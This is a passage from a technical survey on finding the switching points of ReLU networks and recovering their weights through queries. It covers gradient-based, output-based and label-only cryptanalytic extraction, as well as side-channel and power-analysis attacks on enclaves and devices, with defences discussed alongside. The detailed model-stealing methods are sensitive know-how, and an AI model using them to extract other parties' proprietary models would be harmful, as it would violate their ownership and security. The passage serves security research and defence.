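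ReLU(x − c + s) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − s),

which forms a peak of height s at c and is zero at every distance of s or more from c. Given any finite set of test inputs in [0, 1], choose c between them and two different values of s, both smaller than the distance from c to the nearest test or end of the interval. The two resulting networks output zero at every test but differ at c. The same construction defeats an adaptive observer who stops after finitely many zeros, since her tests also leave gaps.

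This failure depends on the activation function. Sarangi and colleagues show that for an analytic network with q parameters, such as one that uses tanh instead of ReLU, almost any 2q + 1 test inputs distinguish all the functions the network can compute. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so an analytic network cannot produce an isolated bump.

*Navigating the Deep* nevertheless assumes that a segment contains no switching points if the slopes at its two ends are equal. Its extrapolation test can fail too. For example, adding ReLU(x − 0.5) to the bump function makes the slope 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The lines extended from the two ends meet at x = 0.5, where the output is zero, as predicted. The search therefore accepts 0.5 as the only switching point and misses the bump between 0.6 and 0.7.

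Exact cancellation requires an exact relation between weights, so it is unlikely in an ordinarily trained network. If the weight 2 in the bump function were 2.001, the slope to the right of the bump would be −0.001 instead of 0, and an observer who could measure this difference would know to split the interval. The published search may therefore work well on trained networks, but its query counts are not guaranteed for every ReLU network.

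### Guarantees despite cancellation

An observer who knows the number of switching points can reliably tell when to stop searching. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, consider a continuous, piecewise linear function whose slope changes at exactly k points. They divide an interval of the line into small cells and compare the output at each cell's midpoint with the average of the outputs at its ends. If these differ, the slope must change within the cell. This test always detects a cell with exactly one change but can miss a cell with several.

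Kim and Kim double the range and halve the cell width in each round until they have found k such cells. Each of these cells must then contain one change, and halving can continue inside it. The search always ends, but no bound on the number of queries holds for all functions, because the gaps between points may be arbitrarily small and the points arbitrarily far away. For example, if the minimum gap is 0.01 and all points lie between −100 and 100, the search needs at most seven rounds, and the last round has about 33,000 cells.

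Chen and colleagues accept that some neurons cannot be found and aim for a network whose output is close to the original's on average. They cut a random line into equal intervals and compare the gradients at neighbouring midpoints. They prove that when close switching points cancel, the neurons involved include a cluster of similar ones. A much smaller network can approximate this cluster, so finding a representative of each cluster is enough. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of inputs and neurons, the bounds on the weights and biases, and the inverse of the permitted error.

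Random tests also give an approximate guarantee. Sarangi and colleagues assume that the network's architecture is known and its parameters lie in a bounded, closed set. Then, with enough random tests, any candidate network that matches the original on all of them is likely to match it on nearly all other inputs from the same distribution. For one input, three hidden neurons and one output, their formula gives about 141,000 tests as enough to limit disagreement to 1% of inputs with 95% confidence. If the tests also record the hidden neurons' outputs, about 63,000 are enough. Neither number has been shown to be necessary. A candidate that passes may still lack a bump that affects fewer than 1% of inputs.

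### Point tests and interval tests

Nowak explains more generally why halving works for thresholds and fails for bumps. His *generalized binary search* starts with N hypotheses, each predicting a yes or no answer to every query. The observer always chooses the query on which the remaining hypotheses are most evenly divided. For thresholds on a line, this is ordinary halving.

Nowak bounds the number of queries using two properties of the hypotheses. The first depends on grouping the queries into cells within which no hypothesis changes its answer. The problem is *k-neighborly* if the observer can get from any cell to any other in steps that each change the answers of at most k hypotheses. This limits how much the balance of answers can change between neighbouring cells.

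The second property is *coherence*, written c*. For any probability distribution over queries, each hypothesis has an absolute difference between its probabilities of yes and no. The largest of these differences depends on the distribution, and c* is the smallest value it can take. c* is near 0 if some distribution makes every hypothesis answer yes about half the time, and near 1 if, under every distribution, some hypothesis almost always gives the same answer.

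The search needs at most ⌈log N/log(1/λ)⌉ queries, where λ is the larger of (1 + c*)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2). For thresholds, testing each end of the line with probability 1/2 gives c* = 0, because every threshold gives no at one end and yes at the other. With k = 1, λ is 2/3, so the bound for N = 1,000 thresholds is 18 queries. Halving needs only 10, so the bound is somewhat loose, but its logarithmic growth in N is correct.

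Suppose each hypothesis is a bump in one of N separate intervals, and the answer is yes only inside the bump. The best distribution tests all the intervals equally often, and c* is 1 − 2/N. For N = 1,000, c* is 0.998, and the bound is larger than the number of queries needed to test every interval in turn. No method that tests single points can improve on that linear scan by more than a constant factor. If the hypotheses are overlapping intervals that each cover at least a tenth of the line, c* is at most 0.8, and 66 queries are enough for 1,000 hypotheses when k = 1.

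Nowak notes that the difficulty disappears if the observer can ask whether the bump lies anywhere in a chosen interval. She can then halve the set of possible positions with each query, so she needs only ⌈log₂ N⌉ queries, or 10 for 1,000 positions.

Comparing complete activation patterns at two points is such an interval test, because the patterns differ whenever a neuron switches between the points. Comparing outputs or slopes works only if the changes cannot cancel. The procedure at the start of this section therefore depends on what the observer can see as well as where she tests.

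### Exact computation from known weights

Someone who has the network's weights and biases can calculate every switching point on a line segment without searching. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a method for this, called ExactLine, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. The sum in each first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate along the segment. If the sum is s at one end and s′ at the other, and these have opposite signs, it reaches zero s/(s − s′) of the way from the first end to the second.

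Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a small network that assesses loan applicants. One neuron computes −1.7·age + income + 3 and another computes 2·age − 1.3·income + 3, with income in thousands of dollars. On the line from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000, the first sum rises from −1 to 2 and the second falls from 4 to −2. The first neuron therefore switches a third of the way along, at about (23.3, 36.7), and the second switches two thirds of the way along, at about (26.7, 43.3).

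For deeper networks, ExactLine cuts the segment at the first layer's switching points. Within each piece, the next layer's sums also change at a constant rate, so ExactLine repeats the calculation there. In the three-neuron network from the first section, neurons 1 and 2 switch at x₂ = 0 on the line x₁ = 0. Below that point, the sum in neuron 3 is −x₂ − 1, which reaches zero at x₂ = −1. Above it, the sum is x₂ − 1, which reaches zero at x₂ = 1. The calculation finds both switching points of neuron 3, even though its state is the same at x₂ = −2 and x₂ = 2. It also finds switching points when the neurons' effects cancel. For the bump function, dividing each bias by its weight and changing the sign gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65.

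The number of pieces can grow quickly with depth. For l ReLU layers of d neurons each, Sotoudeh and Thakur prove a bound of order dˡ. They found that in practice most neurons do not switch along a given segment, and the method often finished within seconds on networks with over 60,000 neurons.

Another test of ExactLine used a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. On a segment that varied the distance to an approaching plane, ExactLine revealed a short stretch where the network recommended a strong left turn, within a longer stretch where it recommended a weak one. Testing a finite set of distances had missed the strong-left stretch.

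## What an observer can measure in place of the activation pattern

So far, the observer has seen the complete activation pattern at every input she tests. In practice, usually only someone who runs the model can see it. Anyone else has to infer whether a neuron has switched from the model's answers or from physical effects of the computation, and the number of queries needed depends on how much each one reveals.

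To compare the possible answers, we can combine the three neurons from the last section, which switch at 0.2, 0.45 and 0.9, into one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.2) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.45) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.9).

Suppose the model also assigns a label, which is "high" when the output exceeds 0.85 and "low" otherwise.

| Input | Pattern | Slope | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 000 | 0 | 0 | low |
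| 0.3 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | low |
| 0.6 | 110 | 3 | 0.7 | low |
| 0.8 | 110 | 3 | 1.3 | high |
| 0.95 | 111 | −2 | 1.5 | high |

The pattern takes four values on this line, so one answer carries at most two bits. Comparing the patterns at two points shows which neurons switch between them. The slope also takes four values and reveals the same switches, but it doesn't show which neuron caused them. A single output reveals little about the switches, because the output also varies where no neuron switches, but the outputs at two nearby points give the slope. The label carries one bit and changes only at x = 0.65, where no neuron switches.

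### Gradients

Milli and colleagues assumed that every answer includes the gradient with respect to the input, since gradients are a common way to explain a model's predictions. In federated learning, participants instead send a server gradients with respect to the weights.

Changes from different neurons can still cancel, but this is less likely in the full gradient than in the slope along one line. Suppose two neurons have weights (1, 0) and (1, 1), the output adds the first and subtracts the second, and both become active as x₁ grows. The slope along x₁ changes by 1 and by −1, so it returns to its old value. The gradient changes by (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1), which the observer can detect.

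An observer who receives only numerical outputs can compute the gradient from them. She queries one input, then changes each entry slightly in turn and divides the change in output by the size of the step. This takes 785 queries for an image with 784 pixels. Along a line, she needs only the slope in the line's direction, which takes two queries. Apart from rounding, each slope is exact if no neuron switches between the two inputs used to compute it.

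### Numerical outputs and intersecting lines

A switch changes the slope because an inactive neuron contributes nothing to it. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum grows at rate r along the line and its output reaches the model's output multiplied by a. If the other neurons keep their states near the switching point, the slope changes by exactly a·r when this neuron becomes active. The output does not jump, so the two straight pieces meet at the switching point. *Navigating the Deep* uses this in its search to predict the switching point from the lines at both ends of the interval.

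Let the output be y₁ with slope m₁ at the left end t₁, and y₂ with slope m₂ at the right end t₂. The lines meet at

t = t₁ + (y₂ − y₁ − m₂(t₂ − t₁)) / (m₁ − m₂).

In the example, the outputs at 0.3 and 0.6 are 0.1 and 0.7, and the slopes there are 1 and 3. The formula gives t = 0.3 + (0.6 − 0.9)/(−2) = 0.45, the exact switching point. Both lines give an output of 0.25 at that point, and one more query confirms it. The search takes five queries, two for each line and one for the check.

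The check fails between 0 and 0.7, where two neurons switch. The lines meet at about 0.367, where they give an output of 0, but the actual output is 0.167. The observer therefore splits the interval at 0.35, repeats the calculation in each half and finds the two switching points, 0.2 and 0.45. She has used nine queries in total, while splitting intervals by comparing slopes would take 82 to locate both points to within a millionth.

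The logarithmic lower bound for halving does not apply here because it assumes that each answer carries one bit. A 64-bit output can take up to 2⁶⁴ values, so a few answers can determine 20 or more binary digits of a position. The adversary who answered the halving queries can also no longer choose where the crossing point lies once she has committed to the two lines, because only one point fits them. Precision therefore depends on how accurately the model returns its outputs rather than on the number of queries.

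The number of queries still grows with the number of switching points, because the observer must isolate each one. For 100 points at random positions, isolation takes about 144 splits on average. With two queries for each split and at most one check for each interval, the search takes at most about 580 queries on average, if no check passes by accident. Comparing slopes until the intervals shrink to a millionth of the line's length would take up to about 2,900 queries.

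*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski et al., 2019) introduced this shortcut for networks with one hidden layer. It adapted a method by Milli and colleagues, which nobody had implemented, to use ordinary outputs instead of gradients.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, applied the shortcut to deeper networks. Once they have recovered the first layers, they calculate where those layers switch along a line and search only between these points, so they don't use queries to find the same switches again. On a network with 210 parameters, they used about 66,000 queries, while Rolnick and Körding's method used about 4 million. Their largest network had 100,480 parameters and took about 3 million queries, or about 30 per parameter.

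Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the check can pass by accident when several neurons switch, as it does for the bump in the last section, but they found this to be rare. The attack's other requirements are more restrictive. It assumes that the model computes with 64-bit numbers, accepts arbitrary inputs and returns its outputs unprocessed. They name detecting the attack, adding noise to the computation and returning only a label as promising defences, and concede that any of these would easily break the attack as presented.

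Switching to a smooth activation function would also help against these attacks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that they extend to other functions made of straight pieces but not to smooth ones such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with no sharp bend. For ReLU networks, comparing slopes remains the standard first step. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), which presents an attack on a defence built into a model's training, still describes the search for switching points as a comparison of slopes.

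### Labels

A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, and it stays the same over large parts of the input space. An observer can repeatedly halve the segment between two inputs with different labels, but this finds a point on the *decision boundary*, where two classes tie for the highest score, and usually no neuron switches there.

The shape of the decision boundary can still reveal switches, because the boundary is flat inside each linear region and can bend where it enters another. Suppose a model chooses between two classes by the sign of x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − 1). Its decision boundary is the line x₂ = 0 up to x₁ = 1 and the line x₂ = x₁ − 1 beyond that, so the bend at (1, 0) is a switching point.

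The observer can find this bend by intersecting the two lines, as she did with numerical outputs, but each point on a line now requires a complete halving search. With a precision of one millionth of the starting interval, a search takes 20 queries, so finding two points on each line and one for the check takes 100 queries instead of five. Finding the direction of a flat piece of the boundary takes one search per input, or 15,680 queries for 784 inputs at the same precision, compared with 785 queries to find the gradient from numerical outputs.

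A bend also gives the observer less information about the neuron's hyperplane than a switching point whose surroundings the observer can measure directly. Each bend lies on both the decision boundary and the hyperplane, so the bends along one fold form a set with two dimensions fewer than the input space. Many hyperplanes contain such a set, so the observer needs a second fold from the same neuron to identify the right one.

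Chen and others published the first label-only attack in 2024, but it worked only on limited kinds of model and took exponential time. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a method for fully connected ReLU networks and argued that the work it requires is polynomial in the number of neurons and the depth. Ito, Miura and Todo disputed this in October 2025 in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, questioning the assumption that an attacker can find bends for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries.

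The assumption fails for neurons that almost never change state. If a neuron is active for a fraction p of random inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). If a neuron is inactive for only one input in a million, an observer would need to try about 500,000 pairs on average to find one that puts it in different states. Ito and colleagues collected a million bends from trained networks and found that each neuron's share of them was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p).

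To measure how rare switches become with depth, they also trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on two sets of small images, and recorded the probability of the least common state of any neuron in each layer. This probability fell exponentially with depth, so a method that relies on random inputs to produce both states would need a number of queries exponential in the depth.

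An attacker can ignore a neuron that is almost always inactive, because its output is almost always zero, but a neuron that is almost always active affects the next layer. Ito and colleagues left out one such active neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the weights of the tenth. The error fell as they used more bends but then levelled off, so further queries could not remove it. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot choose the target's width.

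Earlier researchers had noticed these neurons but thought them less important. One group found none in its model, and Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues called them rare. The new experiments are strong evidence that they matter even if they are rare, since missing a single one can spoil the recovery of the next layer. However, the experiments do not prove that every label-only method needs exponentially many queries. They covered only one type of network and a method that draws its starting points at random. A more directed search for the rare state might do better, though no search can find the switching point of a neuron that never switches.

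Ito and colleagues avoid this problem by using the next layer, where switches are easier to find. While a neuron stays active, its output is an affine function of its inputs, so their method can recover the combined effect of the neuron and the next layer from that layer's bends. The resulting copy matches the original on every input for which the neuron keeps its usual state. Whether label-only extraction is polynomial therefore depends on its goal. Finding each neuron's own switching points can take exponentially many queries, but making a copy that agrees with the original on almost all inputs does not require that many.

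### What leaked from an enclave

Limiting a model's output does not protect it if an observer can measure its computation in other ways. Running time, memory accesses, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions can depend on the numbers a processor handles. Security researchers call these sources of information *side channels*.

Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, studied models inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's administrator. They assumed the attacker is the administrator, can choose the model's inputs and can follow the enclave's memory accesses instruction by instruction. Their main target predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, and therefore 1,100 weights and 100 biases. The layer used an exponential activation function instead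 of ReLU.

The leak came from the code that calculates the exponential, which follows different paths for different ranges of its input. For example, it stops early for inputs above about 88.72, where the result would be too large to store. An attacker who counts the executed instructions can therefore tell which range the sum w·x + b falls in, without seeing the model's output.

Although the exponential is smooth, the path its code takes thus shows which side of a cut w·x + b is on, as a ReLU neuron's state does. The difference is that the cut is at a known value c. When halving has found an input x at which the code changes paths, the attacker knows that w·x + b = c, which is one linear equation for the neuron's 11 weights and its bias. Twelve suitable equations determine all of them. The equations must involve at least two different cuts, because points from a single cut lie on one hyperplane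 and don't determine the scale of the weights. The distance between two parallel hyperplanes with known values of c determines this scale, which can't be recovered from a ReLU neuron's state alone.

For the number of queries, Spielman and colleagues give the formula

Q = P·N·S,

where P is the number of unknown parameters per neuron, N the number of neurons in the first layer and S the number of halving steps. With P = 12 and N = 100, a search of 20 steps takes 24,000 queries and one of 55 steps takes 66,000. A short calibration, which finds a suitable starting interval for each weight, comes on top.

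| Steps | Average error | Largest error | Queries by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.84 | 786 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 0.272 | 156 | 18,000 |
| 20 | 0.0080 | 4.50 | 24,000 |
| 25 | 0.00054 | 0.255 | 30,000 |
| 30 | 0.00039 | 0.151 | 36,000 |
| 55 | 0.00042 | 0.147 | 66,000 |

Between 15 and 20 steps, the average error fell by a factor of 34, close to the factor of 32 that five halvings should give. It stopped improving after 30 steps, so the last 25 steps added 30,000 queries with almost no benefit. Spielman and colleagues put the average error at 20 steps below 1%, but the worst parameter was still off by 4.5. They suspect that such large errors come from rounding in the equations for neurons with very small weights. Adding three equations per neuron reduced the largest error at 25 steps by 28%.

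The attack was much less successful in deeper layers, because the attacker controls their inputs only through the earlier layers. For example, a sigmoid neuron outputs numbers between 0 and 1, which may be too small to move the next layer's sums across a cut. In a second network with sigmoid neurons, the attack recovered the first layer but only partial information about the second.

ReLU did not leak in the same software under default settings. When Spielman and colleagues switched off the compiler's optimisations, the instruction count revealed whether the sum was positive, which is the information ordinary halving requires. They note that the default version was safe only by accident.

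Spielman and colleagues mainly recommend writing activation functions whose branches and memory accesses do not depend on the data, as developers of cryptographic software already do. Restricting the range of inputs would also hinder the search, which relies on very large values, and limiting the number of queries would slow it down, but they regard these only as additional measures. Some newer processors can stop an administrator from counting single instructions, but this does not hide all memory accesses.

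ReLU code that always takes the same time to run does not necessarily stop someone who can measure the device itself. In *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2024) took physical measurements of a microcontroller running such code and could still distinguish the traces of an active neuron from those of an inactive one. An observer can therefore tell whether a single chosen neuron is active, and can again locate each switching point on an interval of length 1 to within ε using about log₂(1/ε) queries. The copy of their largest fully connected network, with 1.7 million parameters, reached 93.2% fidelity, a measure of how closely its predictions match the original's.

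### The limits of power analysis

Other attacks try to read the weights directly from a device's power consumption. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how power consumption would vary with the input, then keeps the value whose prediction best fits the measurements. This technique comes from cryptography, where attackers use it to recover secret keys. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues found in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) that it transfers to neural networks far less well than earlier demonstrations had suggested.

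In simulation, an ideal attacker whose measurements contain no noise needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key of AES, a widely used cipher. Each trace comes from one run of the computation. For an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

One reason is rounding. The model computes with 16-bit numbers, and the next one after 8 is about 8.0078. Adding 0.0030 or 0.0031 to a running total of 8 therefore leaves it at 8, so two neighbouring weights can produce identical traces. The other reason is that a classifier discards information as it processes an image. Data in deeper layers vary less from image to image, so the attacker has fewer ways to tell the candidates apart.

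An approximate copy is much easier to obtain. About 5,000 noise-free traces gave a copy of the eight-layer network with the same accuracy as the original. Deeper networks needed many more traces. An 11-layer network needed 20,000, and 200,000 were too few for a 21-layer network.

Noise makes the attack even harder. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level by reproducing an earlier experiment on a graphics processor. That experiment used random weights and supplied the correct values of all preceding weights, so errors could not accumulate. Under these conditions, the simulated attack recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights exactly. On a trained network, with errors carried forward, it recovered 33.9% in the first layer and 1.74% in the second, even with more than 12 million traces.

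These results are compatible with the successful attacks on the enclave and the microcontroller, which need much less information from each trace. The enclave attack uses a noise-free trace and only has to determine which range a sum falls in, while the microcontroller attack has to distinguish two states. The power attack must pick each weight from about 35,000 16-bit numbers between −5 and 5, and it needs the earlier weights to do so.

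## From switching points to weights and biases

A switching point is a single input, but copying a neuron requires all its weights and its bias. An observer who sees only a first-layer neuron's state needs as many switching points as the neuron has inputs, but if she sees gradients, she needs just one.

### Fitting a hyperplane

Every switching point x of a first-layer neuron satisfies w·x + b = 0, which is one linear equation in the d weights and the bias. If no flat set of fewer than d − 1 dimensions contains all d points, their equations determine the weights and bias up to a common factor. Halving finds each point in log₂(L/ε) queries, so finding all d points takes about d·log₂(L/ε) queries. For 100 inputs and L/ε = 1,048,576, that is 2,000 queries.

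This count is tight. Suppose the observer wants to find, to a precision of ε, where the hyperplane crosses each of d parallel segments of length L in general position. Any choice of one point per segment lies on some hyperplane, so there are (L/ε)ᵈ possible results. Telling them apart takes at least d·log₂(L/ε) yes-or-no answers.

Copying the network's function does not require knowing the unknown factor. Rolnick and Körding point out that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves it unchanged. Queries can therefore reveal the weights only up to scale and order.

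Take a neuron with weights (2, 1) and bias −2, and suppose the observer has found the crossings (1, 0) and (0, 2). They give the equations w₁ + b = 0 and 2w₂ + b = 0, so w₁ = −b and w₂ = −b/2. If she sets b = −2 to fix the scale, she gets the correct weights. Now suppose her search misplaced the first crossing by 0.001, at (1.001, 0). The effect depends on where the second crossing lies:

| Second crossing | Distance between the true crossings | Fitted weights | Rotation of the line |
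|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 2.24 | (1.998, 1.000) | 0.02° |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.224 | (1.998, 1.009) | 0.23° |
| (0.99, 0.02) | 0.0224 | (1.998, 1.099) | 2.2° |

The line rotates by roughly the sideways error divided by the distance between the points. If the points are a hundred times closer together, the error in the angle is about a hundred times larger, and the second weight is off by 10%.

With three or more inputs, points can be far apart and still determine the hyperplane poorly if they spread little in some direction within it. For example, (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.01, 0) lie almost on one line, so raising the last coordinate of the third point by 0.001 tilts the plane about that line by 5.7°.

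In the first layer, the observer can choose points that are far apart because the hyperplane runs through the whole input space. In deeper layers, a neuron's boundary is flat only within a linear region, so the points have to be close together. Rolnick and Körding collect crossings on many short segments around a known switching point and fit a hyperplane by linear regression. They search far from the origin, where boundaries are farther apart. Extra points help average out independent errors, but the close spacing still magnifies the errors that remain.

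*Navigating the Deep* identifies two further sources of error. The first is error in the measured slopes, which shifts a crossing when the observer finds it by intersecting two lines. The shift equals the slope error times the distance to the point of measurement, divided by the change in slope. Crossings where the slope hardly changes are therefore unreliable, and leaving them out made the recovery of one network's first layer three times as precise. The second source is the unknown scale of neurons recovered earlier. If these scales differ greatly, small errors in the equations for the next layer cause large errors in the solution. Rescaling the equations made the third-layer weights measured at single points about ten times as precise.

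### Reading weights from a gradient jump

Suppose the network multiplies the neuron's output by 3 and adds it to the outputs of other neurons. When the neuron becomes active, the gradient of the network's output changes by 3·(2, 1) = (6, 3). The other neurons don't affect this change unless one of them switches at the same point. The change alone gives the direction of the weights. Since the neuron switches at (1, 0), its bias on the same scale is −6.

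So one search replaces d searches, and the magnification disappears. If the observer misplaces the crossing by 0.001, the bias becomes −6.006 but the weights remain exact.

Milli and colleagues built an algorithm on such jumps for networks with one hidden layer of h neurons and no biases:

1. Run the halving search described earlier on the points u + tv, where u and v are random and t lies between −l and l, until an interval of length at most ε encloses the leftmost switch.
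2. Subtract the gradient at the left end from the gradient at the right end. The difference is one neuron's weight vector times its output weight, up to a sign.
3. Repeat from the right end of the short interval until there are h such vectors.
4. Query the output at h inputs from one linear region and at the h opposite inputs, then solve 2h linear equations to find the missing signs.

After on the order of h·log(h/δ) queries, the algorithm provably returns a network that equals the original at every input, with probability at least 1 − δ. If it fails, it reports the failure. The theorem assumes that the weight vectors have length 1, no two are parallel, and they are linearly independent. Rescaling and merging neurons can ensure the first two conditions, so only linear independence restricts which networks the theorem covers.

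The query count does not depend on the number of inputs, d. A neuron with weight vector A switches at t = −(A·u)/(A·v). The entries of u and v are independent and normally distributed, so A·u and A·v follow the same standard normal distribution for any d. The distance between two neurons' switching points likewise depends on the angle between their weight vectors, not on d. The same range l and precision ε therefore work in any dimension, and each gradient contains all d entries at once.

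The network has dh + h parameters, and each query returns only about d numbers, so every method needs at least on the order of h queries. The algorithm exceeds this minimum by a logarithmic factor. Without access to gradients, the observer must estimate them from outputs, which raises the number of queries to the order of dh·log(h/δ).

Milli and colleagues also trained a copy to match the gradients of the original, a simpler approach that works for any architecture. In one experiment, they queried an image classifier with random noise instead of images. Ten gradient queries gave a copy with 50% accuracy on ten classes, while 10,000 ordinary queries gave only 11%, barely better than guessing.

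### Neurons that are almost identical

The theorem's constants grow as two weight vectors approach each other, and Chen and colleagues explain that this cannot be avoided. Without a limit on how similar neurons may be, no bounded number of queries can recover them all. Compare these two networks with one input:

- ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − g)
- 2·ReLU(x − a − g/2)

Both output 0 for x ≤ a and 2x − 2a − g for x ≥ a + g. Only a query between a and a + g can distinguish them, and g can be as small as we like.

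For the same reason, confusing them causes little error. The outputs differ by at most g/2, and only inside the gap. With g = 0.001, the largest error is 0.0005.

Chen, Klivans and Meka extend this idea to many inputs in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, the conference version of their paper. They call two neurons close if the angle between their weight vectors is small and their biases nearly match after rescaling. If all neurons in a group are close to each other, either an affine function or two neurons facing opposite ways across one hyperplane can approximate the group. If two neurons are not close, their switching points on a random line are usually far enough apart for the observer to separate them.

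Their algorithm treats each gradient difference along the random line as a candidate neuron. Linear regression then finds a weighted sum of the candidates that fits the original network's outputs. The resulting network may not contain the original neurons, but its mean squared error on normally distributed inputs is at most ε.

This generality comes with a weak bound. For k neurons close to a common one, the bound on the squared error grows like k²(Δ^(2/5) + α²), where Δ limits the sine of the angle and α limits the mismatch in bias. When the first term dominates, making the bound ten times smaller requires an angle about 300 times smaller. The polynomial query count therefore doesn't guarantee that the method is practical.

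### Lower bounds for a single neuron

An observer who sees a single neuron's output directly can find its weights and bias without locating a switching point. For the neuron with weights (2, 1) and bias −2, the outputs at (2, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 3) are 4, 6 and 5. Increasing the first input by 1 adds 2 and increasing the second by 1 adds 1, which gives the weights. The bias is 4 − 2·2 − 1·2 = −2. In general, d + 1 suitable active inputs determine the neuron exactly, including its scale.

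The difficulty is finding the first active input. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a lower bound of roughly 1/p + d queries, where p is again the share of random inputs that activate the neuron, and this search accounts for the 1/p term.

They also show that the observer must be free to choose her inputs. If she can only pick from a pool of m inputs drawn at random in advance, she needs at least on the order of d/(p·log m) answers, ignoring smaller factors, even if every answer is correct. For d = 1,000 and a neuron that is active for 0.135% of random inputs, 1/p + d is about 1,740, while d/p is about 740,000. Dividing by log m reduces the second number, but only a pool of more than polynomial size would close the gap. An observer who chooses freely can make all further queries near the first input that activates the neuron, where the neuron is usually active too. A pool of random inputs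 contains few such nearby inputs when d is large.

### Why deeper boundaries bend

A neuron in the second layer has a flat boundary only where the set of active first-layer neurons stays the same. In the three-neuron network from the first section, the sum in neuron 3 is 2x₁ − 1 when neurons 1 and 2 are both active, so its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.5. The sum in neuron 1 is x₁ − x₂, so neuron 1 is inactive above (0.5, 0.5). There the sum in neuron 3 becomes x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the boundary continues along a sloping line.

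The bend shows how strongly the two neurons are connected. The gradient of neuron 3's sum changes from (2, 0) to (1, 1) when neuron 1 becomes inactive. The difference, (1, −1), is neuron 1's weight vector multiplied by the weight of its connection to neuron 3, which is 1. An observer who measures the boundary sees only the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), not the lengths of the gradients. But if she already knows neuron 1, the difference must be a multiple of (1, −1), so if the second gradient is (1, 1), the first must be (2, 0).

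Rolnick and Körding prove that the boundaries determine the weights and biases of all hidden layers, up to order and scale, in almost every fully connected ReLU network that meets two conditions. Neighbouring regions must compute different affine functions, and the boundaries of any two connected neurons must intersect. The boundaries also reveal the order of the layers. Where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither bends, both neurons are in the same layer.

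To find the first layer, their algorithm fits a hyperplane at each switching point and tests whether distant points on that hyperplane are also switching points, which fails if the boundary bends. They expect the number of queries for this layer to grow as the number of inputs times the total number of neurons times a logarithmic factor.

### Weights that stay hidden

At a switching point in a deeper layer, the observer can measure only the weights from neurons that are active there. At one point she might find (2, 4, 0, 6, 0), where the zeros stand for missing weights, and at another (1, 2, 0, 0, 5). The first two entries have the same ratio in both, so she may conclude that the points belong to the same neuron, double the second vector and combine them into (2, 4, 0, 6, 10), which still lacks the third weight.

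*Navigating the Deep* shows why this procedure had never worked beyond the third hidden layer in practice. If a layer has five active neurons but an earlier layer has only three, changing the input can move the five outputs in at most three independent directions, so the equations for the next layer's weights have many solutions. In a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the switching points in the fourth layer gave a unique solution. Combining the possible solutions from pairs of points made at least 90% of the points usable.

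The other obstacle is that the observer does not know which layer a switching point belongs to. Points from a deeper neuron can fit together so well that they look like a neuron in the layer under attack. The improved attack rejects many of these points by checking where boundaries bend. If a boundary bends where no recovered neuron switches, it belongs to a deeper layer. The attack then discards groups that contain few points or that match many points already rejected.

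If a neuron never switches in the region the observer searches, she can ignore it or absorb its effect into later layers, as in the last section. It is harder when two connected neurons both switch but she cannot measure the weight between them. Take a network with one input whose first layer computes p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 2), and whose second layer computes ReLU(p + 0.5q − 1). The second-layer neuron switches only at x = 1, where q is inactive, so the switching point does not depend on the weight 0.5, even though that weight affects the output for every x above 2. *Navigating the Deep* calls such weights unreachable. In one network, collecting twice as many switching points reduced the number of weights that were merely hard to find from 11 to 5, but the number of unreachable weights stayed at 8.

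### Why signs need separate work

A gradient jump does not show on which side of the boundary the neuron is active. The jump (6, 3) on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 fits both 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) and 3·ReLU(2 − 2x₁ − x₂). These functions differ by 6x₁ + 3x₂ − 6, which is affine and therefore has no switching points. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of active sides, all of which produce the same jumps.

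In the networks that Milli and colleagues studied, the neurons' vectors are linearly independent, which removes the ambiguity. The gradient at any input is the sum of the active neurons' vectors, and only one combination gives that sum. In deeper layers, the observer often has fewer independent directions than neurons, so several combinations remain possible. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov tried all of them in 2020, which is feasible only for narrow layers.

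*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* introduced a statistical test. The observer moves the input slightly to either side of a switching point, in a direction that changes the neuron's sum as much as possible. The network's output should change more on the active side, because the neuron blocks the change when it is inactive. Other neurons also affect the output, so she repeats the test at many points and takes a majority vote.

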